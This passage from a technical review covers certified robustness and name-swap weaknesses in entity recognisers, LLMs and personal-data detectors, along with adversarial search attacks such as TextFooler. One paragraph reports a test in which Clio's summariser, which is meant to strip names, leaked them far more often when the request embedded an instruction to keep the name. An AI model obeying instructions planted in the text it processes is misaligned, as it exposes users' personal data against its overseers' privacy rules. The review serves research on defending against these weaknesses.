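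With 40% of the words masked, a single altered word survives in 60% of the copies. It could therefore cut even a unanimous vote to 40%, so a median of 1 is impossible. The likely cause is that the printed procedure raises d until the test fails and then returns the d that failed. If so, every median is one too high, and the headline result of five words on news should be four. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (*CERT-ED*, 2024) reran RanMASK on the same news data with 80% masking and got a median of 2 instead of 3.

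Masking 90% of the words makes the film-review classifier much less accurate because a review's sentiment often depends on one or two words, and most masked copies hide them. News articles contain more words that indicate their topic, so masking is less likely to hide them all. A name's label is more like the sentiment case, since it depends on the name and a few words nearby.

RanMASK also did well against actual search attacks, but part of that result came from voting. With only 5% of the words masked, a BERT news classifier kept 68.6% accuracy under TextFooler with voting and 13.2% with score averaging. The formula gives no guarantee at that masking rate. Zeng and colleagues explain that nearly all copies vote the same way, so a small edit doesn't change the count and the search gets no signal about which edits help. They recommend averaging scores when testing a defence.

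### Where guarantees for text stand

RanMASK's guarantee covers only replaced words, so inserting one word voids it. Huang and colleagues delete random words instead of masking them, which yields a guarantee against any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements. At a deletion rate of 90%, the median text in a spam collection was certified against six edits. This is the maximum at that rate, because seven edits could affect more than half the copies (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%). The follow-up *AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion rate to each text, for instance to its length. *RobustMask* (2025) uses masked copies to protect systems that rank documents.

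*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to large language models. The method first uses a language model to cut the text down to its most informative words. It then makes copies in which synonyms replace some of those words, discards copies whose meaning strays from the main group, and counts the votes. The bound uses the same Δ as RanMASK, but the argument for it is weaker here. Unlike a placeholder, a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the copies of the clean and altered texts needn't match. Also, the guarantee applies to the shortened text, and an edit to the full text could change which words are kept.

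Other researchers limit how far a model's output can move when the numbers representing a word change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) does this by penalising steep responses during training, and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also penalises sudden changes in steepness. *S-GBT* reports up to 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a question-topic dataset. Despite its name, this figure is accuracy under an actual attack, not the share of texts with a proven guarantee, and it counts only texts the model classified correctly before the attack. The model classified 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, against 72.6% with ordinary training, so it got roughly 57% of all texts right under attack.

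Both methods assume the attacker picks from a fixed list, here the eight nearest neighbours of each word. Bouri and Saoud themselves call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. This assumption is even less realistic for names, since any town can replace Bari. Balasubramanian and colleagues also doubt that such methods would work for names. Synonyms have similar representations, so a model only has to be stable over a small region, but the representations of names in a large class are widely scattered.

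### Why names are harder

A 20-word version of the example is "Nadia Petrov flew from Bari on a cold morning in early spring to work for Reuters as a senior editor". If each copy keeps four words, 80% of the copies hide "Bari". Only about 3% keep both "flew" and "from", the words that show Bari is a place, so most votes on its label would be guesses.

One remedy is to keep "Bari" in every copy, along with, for example, three of the other 19 words chosen at random. One altered context word then survives in 16% of the copies, and at least one of two altered context words survives in 30%. This could certify Bari's label against two context replacements, provided "location" gets more than 80% of the votes. But an entity swap changes the one word that every copy keeps, so Δ is 1 and the method guarantees nothing against it. The method also takes more computation, because each of the 20 words needs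 its own set of copies.

The opposite remedy is to hide "Bari" in every copy. Replacing it with "Gdynia" then can't change any vote, but the recogniser has to work from context alone. Agarwal and colleagues found that BERT did this poorly even with all the other words visible.

An entity's replacement can also differ in length. Replacing "Bari" with "New York" adds a word, so a guarantee that covers only one-for-one word replacements does not apply. A guarantee based on randomly deleting words can cover added words, but a copy with "Bari" deleted has no position left to label.

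RanMASK's guarantee is also unsuitable for named entity recognition because it covers every possible replacement word. This suits topic classification of news stories, where changing a few words should not change the topic. But a recogniser should label "home" in "flew from home" differently from "Bari" in "flew from Bari". A useful guarantee would have to cover every name of the same type and nothing else, and nobody has a complete list of such names.

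The closest work comes from image and graph analysis, where models also give many labels to one input. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) mentions entity recognition as such a task and points out that an attacker has only one altered input with which to change all the labels. Suppose a sentence has three names far apart, and the label of each is safe against one edit nearby but not two. An attacker who can make two edits could change any one of the labels, so certifying each name separately guarantees none of them. But the two edits can change only one label, so a collective certificate guarantees that at least two of the labels stay the same. On a graph of scientific papers, the collective certificate raised the average number of tolerated changes from 7 to 351.

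That method helps only if each label depends on a small neighbourhood, whereas BERT can draw on the whole sentence. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) relax this requirement in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* by adding less noise to the parts of the input that matter most for a given label and more noise elsewhere. In a recogniser, the name would get the least noise and so the weakest protection. They tested the method on images and graphs. Nobody seems to have tested a certificate of robustness to altered text on an entity recogniser.

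*Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Conformal Prediction* gives entity recognition a different kind of guarantee. For each sentence, the recogniser returns a set of possible label sequences, built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Conformal prediction uses labelled sentences to achieve that rate and assumes that new sentences come from the same source. An entity swap breaks that assumption, so the set may miss the correct sequence more often than the chosen rate allows.

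## Testing large language models and personal-data detectors

Fine-tuned language models now match or beat BERT-style encoders on clean news text, but researchers know much less about how well they handle altered text. The few direct tests suggest that they still miss or mislabel unfamiliar names, though the newest models do so less often than those from a year or two earlier. These errors matter most in programs that find and remove personal data, because a missed name exposes that data.

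### Clean scores and a test of memory

Zhan and colleagues found that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat a plain BERT tagger by about two points on both CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes. But on GENIA, a set of molecular biology abstracts, the best encoder-based system beat every language model they compared by at least 4 points.

Encoders also lead on medical text. Ye and Mitchell (2026), in *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*, compared BERT models pretrained on medical text with five language models. On NCBI-disease, the best encoder scored 89.1, a fine-tuned Mistral model scored 86.9, and GPT-4o with ten worked examples scored 74.5. Language models did better than encoders when labelled data was scarce. On a dataset with 21 entity types and only 20 labelled abstracts, Mistral with ten worked examples scored 43.3 and the best encoder scored 37.0. With 100 abstracts, the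 encoder scored 50.2 and Mistral scored 45.4.

In the "noisy settings" mentioned in that paper's full title, Ye and Mitchell put wrong labels into the worked examples in the prompt but left the text itself unchanged. They conclude that language models tolerate such errors fairly well. This is useful to anyone with cheap, unreliable labels, but it does not show how the models handle new names or new contexts.

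Zhan and colleagues tested whether language models score well because they memorized pairs of names and labels during pretraining. They used CoNLL-2003 and CleanCoNLL, a corrected version that is unlikely to be in the pretraining data because users have to rebuild it with a script. They first gave eight models five worked examples without fine-tuning. All eight scored far below their fine-tuned versions, so memory from pretraining was clearly not enough to produce the fine-tuned scores.

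They then fine-tuned the models for the symbol experiment mentioned earlier, using data in which A replaced ORG and B replaced PER. On CoNLL-2003, the average F1 changed by −0.17 points when the prompt explained the letters and by +0.01 when it didn't. On CleanCoNLL, the changes were −0.04 and +0.02, respectively.

Such small changes don't rule out memorising or show how the models would handle new names, because the names in the sentences stay the same. If Reuters is always labelled A in the training sentences, a model can memorise "Reuters, A" as easily as "Reuters, ORG". A program that only looks up names from the training data would score the same with either set of labels.

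One of the paper's examples suggests that knowledge of particular names does matter. In "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", an encoder-based recogniser missed the person, but the fine-tuned Llama found him. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to Llama's world knowledge. Such knowledge can help only with people who appear in the pretraining text.

### Name origin, capitals and punctuation

Otmakhova and colleagues did change the names, and found that prompted language models were about as sensitive to this as fine-tuned encoders. Their results for other edits show where the two kinds of model differ. The table gives the average change in a sentence's F1, in points, counting gains as well as losses. The last column gives each model's smallest value across the 17 kinds of edit.

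| Model | Names from distant regions | Capitals changed | Punctuation changed | Mildest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 25.1 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 27.6 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 29.0 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.0 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27.0 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
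| DeepSeek R1 | 27.8 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |

The capitals edit changed "Battlefield 3" to "battlefield 3", for example, or put a whole word in capitals. It strongly affected most models, which makes sense because capital letters help identify names in English. It hardly affected BERT, which may not have been able to distinguish capitals from lower case. In two of the other tasks that Otmakhova and colleagues tested, sentiment and contradictions in dialogue, changing the capitals did not alter BERT's result on any sentence. This would be expected from the version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, but the paper lists the case-sensitive version.

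The last column also casts doubt on the finding that reasoning models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are less robust than ordinary language models. Every edit, even the mildest, seemed to affect these two. But Otmakhova and colleagues ran them at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, and ran the other three prompted models at a setting that mostly prevents this. The measure counts any change in F1, so random variation makes a model look less robust. Running the original sentences twice would show how large this variation is. If it accounts for about 6 of GPT-5's points on every edit, GPT-5 hardly reacts to punctuation, but the effect of the names is still large.

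The labels may also have inflated the effect of the names. Crowd workers gave the edited sentences new labels, while the original sentences kept their Few-NERD labels. The prompted models were not trained on Few-NERD's labelling rules, so their answers may agree better with the crowd workers' judgement. This could partly explain why models mostly did better on the names from distant regions.

Otmakhova and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5 what kind of edit the sentence had undergone. Its score for capitals improved by 3.7 points, but its score for names didn't improve.

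### Names that the training data lacks

The Sanskrit benchmark *Padārtha* measures how much fine-tuning improves two open language models over prompting them with five worked examples per verse. The table gives recall, using five broad entity types, on names that appear in exactly the same form in the training data and on names that don't.

| Recogniser | Names in the training data | Other names |
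|---|---|---|
| CRF | 71.9% | 8.8% |
| MuRIL, an encoder, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 30.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B, prompted | 59.3% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3% | 67.2% |

Fine-tuning raised Gemma's recall by 17.7 points on names from the training data and by 0.7 points on the others. Qwen's recall rose by 51.4 and 7.3 points, respectively. The comparison isn't exact because the prompted models worked in two steps, marking names and then choosing types. Still, the fine-tuned language models had almost the same profile as the encoder, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from the training data and not from the type of model.

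These gaps are far wider than the 13.5-point gap between repeated and new names for BERT on English CoNLL. Sanskrit names change endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a familiar name with a new ending counts as unseen. The researchers also chose test verses with rare names.

Gemini did much better on unseen names than the other models, but its pretraining data may have included these names, since the text is the *Mahābhārata*, an ancient epic that has long been public. Gemini also marked more words as names, which raises recall, and its precision was 66%, against 79% for the fine-tuned models.

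### Names that look like something else

Tools that detect personal data have to find names that resemble other words. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* introduces AmBench, a collection of about 12,000 real names that each differ by one letter from a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. The researchers had GPT-4o write two-sentence texts that would make sense with either a person or a thing. They picked five texts by hand for each of these groups and inserted each name into its group's texts, which made about 60,000 test cases. For comparison, they used 200 popular American first names. The table gives the share of names that each system identified as a person's.

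| System | Popular names | Like a place | Like an organisation | Like a mineral | All ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.991 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.993 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.981 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
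| Flair | 0.965 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Flair, an older recogniser that labels only the four CoNLL types, did as well as most of the best language models. The researchers later added Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which found 92 to 93% of the ambiguous names. Newer generations have reduced this weakness a lot but haven't removed it.

AmBench is a poor test of whether a model uses context, because its texts don't show whether a name refers to a person. In "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", Adomite could be a person or a substance. "Person" is correct only because the surname exists and no such substance does. The researchers asked 204 volunteers to label some of the names that language models often got wrong. The volunteers recognised 66% of them as people, but also mistook 40% of the real places, companies, minerals and other things for people.

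The benchmark mainly measures whether a system treats an odd word as a name when in doubt. That is the right policy for a program that removes personal data, since blanking out a mineral's name by mistake does little harm. But every name in the main test belongs to a person, so a system that marks every strange word as a name loses few points.

Because language models follow instructions, they also have a weakness that taggers can't have. Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models, has Claude summarise conversations and leave out names. The researchers gave its summariser requests to paraphrase texts with ambiguous names, and the summaries leaked the name in 3.9% of cases. When the request also asked for the name to stay unchanged, the leak rate rose to 18.2%, as the summariser followed an instruction meant for the chatbot. The leak rate for popular names was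 7.6% with or without that instruction.

### Irregular text in personal-data detection

Hurriedly typed text can be as hard for a detector as an unusual name. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested three detectors on 100 clean examples and 560 irregular ones, such as run-on text without punctuation, abbreviations, typos, chatty messages and mixtures of English and Spanish. The detectors were spaCy, Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted without examples. Each cell gives the score on clean text, then on irregular text.

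| Detector | F1 | Recall, persons | Recall, locations | Recall, card numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 0.755 / 0.691 | 0.967 / 0.951 | 0.725 / 0.457 | – |
| Presidio | 0.818 / 0.762 | 0.967 / 0.951 | 0.725 / 0.457 | 0.900 / 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.921 / 0.848 | 0.733 / 0.777 | 0.938 / 0.471 | 1.000 / 0.543 |

F1 can't be used to rank the detectors because each is scored only on the types of data it supports. spaCy and Presidio have identical recall on persons and locations because Presidio, which finds numbers and email addresses with fixed patterns, passes names and places to spaCy by default. Zafar and Nowaczyk write that detection of locations collapsed in all three architectures, but the evidence comes from only two systems.

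spaCy missed invented towns such as Salaston and Kellieborough, or labelled places like East David as people. Qwen often found the town but merged it into the street address, so the scorer counted the location as missing. It also labelled many card numbers as social security numbers. Blanking out everything Qwen found would still have hidden the data in both cases.

The matching rule errs in the other direction because it counts a prediction as correct if it has the right type and overlaps the true name at all. Marking only "William" in "William Stevenson" is therefore a success, even though the surname stays visible. Recall under these rules is not a leak rate, and we can't tell from these figures whether it is too high or too low. A better measure for redaction would be the share of personal data that is still readable afterwards.

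The researchers wrote the texts as templates and filled them with generated names and numbers. The 560 irregular examples come from only 56 templates, so one awkward template can make a detector fail on ten examples. A stronger language model might do better than Qwen2.5-3B, which is small and produced unreadable output for 14 of the 560 texts. Qwen2.5-3B was still the best of the three on typos, with an F1 of 0.869 against 0.522 for spaCy.

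Zafar and Nowaczyk propose running all three detectors and merging their output, but they haven't tested this. For names and places, this would amount to using two detectors, since Presidio would return the same results as spaCy.

### A tagger made from a language model

OpenAI's Privacy Filter combines the two kinds of recogniser. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe taking a small language model pretrained to predict the next token, replacing its output layer with one that scores tags, and letting each token draw on the text after it as well as before it. A search over whole tag sequences, much like a CRF's, then picks the spans. The model labels eight kinds of personal data and secrets in one pass, without generating text.

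On a public benchmark of synthetic personal data, the filter found 98% of the personal-data tokens. De Bourcy and colleagues also tested it on ten groups of texts in which the data was disguised, broken up or misleadingly described. Recall ranged from 0.631 to 0.976 and precision from 0.273 to 0.949. Recall was below 0.7 in four groups, which contained just over half of the 1,371 examples. The filter wasn't tested on undisguised versions of the same texts, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall is due to the disguise. Three of the groups have fewer than 50 examples each.

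Another test measured how much the filter depends on context. It used very short English texts in which a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came before the data, after it, or not at all.

| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| All eight types | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

The filter recognised most names without any context, but a bare string of digits is ambiguous. Clues helped more when they came before the personal data, perhaps because the underlying model was trained to process text from left to right. The overall figures need some caution, because the model card elsewhere gives a recall of 0.956 for what appears to be the same set of English texts with the clue first.

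The card warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions. Name swaps exposed the same weakness in BERT. The card doesn't report results by name origin, so users can't tell how large the problem is in the filter.

### The missing defence experiment

None of these studies reports testing entity substitution, letter scrambling or mask-token masking as a defence for a fine-tuned generative model. Privacy Filter comes closest, because de Bourcy and colleagues built part of its training data in a way that resembles entity substitution, replacing personal data with other strings of a matching format and placing them in natural text. But they give no results for a filter trained without these examples, so the effect of the examples is unknown.

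The missing experiment would be fairly cheap, because Zhan and colleagues have shown how to fine-tune open models for the task:

1. Take the OntoNotes training data and make five versions of equal size. One contains every sentence twice. The others contain every sentence once, plus a copy with names from elsewhere in the training data, with names from Wikidata, with scrambled names or with masked names.
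2. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on each version, using inline brackets as the output format. Train RoBERTa-CRF on the same five versions, to link the results to those of Lin and colleagues.
3. Test every model on the original sentences, on sentences with swapped names, on sentences with replaced context words, and on sentences in which a name's usual type conflicts with the context.
4. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds. Report clean F1 and the recovered share, and count missed names and wrong types separately.

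The doubled version matters because the extra copies also give a model more training steps. Without it, any gain from longer training would look like a gain from the defence.

Generative models raise two problems that encoders don't. Llama has no mask token from pretraining, so researchers would have to use a spare token or an ordinary word such as "something" instead. The model also has to copy a scrambled name such as "Xkqoe Wzbfuh" into its output letter by letter, and a copying error would count as a missed name. Researchers should therefore count copying errors separately, both in training and on unfamiliar names in the test.

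Test names also need to be chosen more carefully than they did for BERT. Most names in Wikidata appear in a large model's pretraining data, so a random draw may be too easy. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, recall on names resembling organisations and bacteria generally rose with the number of Google results for the name. Sorting the test names by such a count would show whether a defence helps with rare names or only with common ones. None of the test names should appear in the training copies.

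The test would have to be large. Suppose a swap lowers the F1 from 91 to 76. If the defences work as well as they did for RoBERTa-CRF, entity substitution would recover 4% of the loss (0.6 points) and letter scrambling 10% (1.5 points). With 10,000 test names and a recall of 76%, the standard error of each model's recall is about 0.4 points, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.6 points if their errors are independent. A single run could easily miss the smaller gain or show a gain that size by chance. Testing all models on the same names and averaging over seeds would make the comparison more precise.

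People who only prompt a model can try the same idea by putting unfamiliar names in the worked examples. The AmBench researchers tried something similar, telling the models that an unusual word might be a name and adding one example in which "Italys" is a person. Recall on the ambiguous names rose from 0.78 to 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.86 to 0.92 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.84 to 0.87 for gpt-oss-20B. But the example closely resembled the test texts, so the researchers treat these figures as a rough upper limit. A fairer trial would take the examples from a different kind of text and include sentences in which the unusual word really is a mineral or a town.
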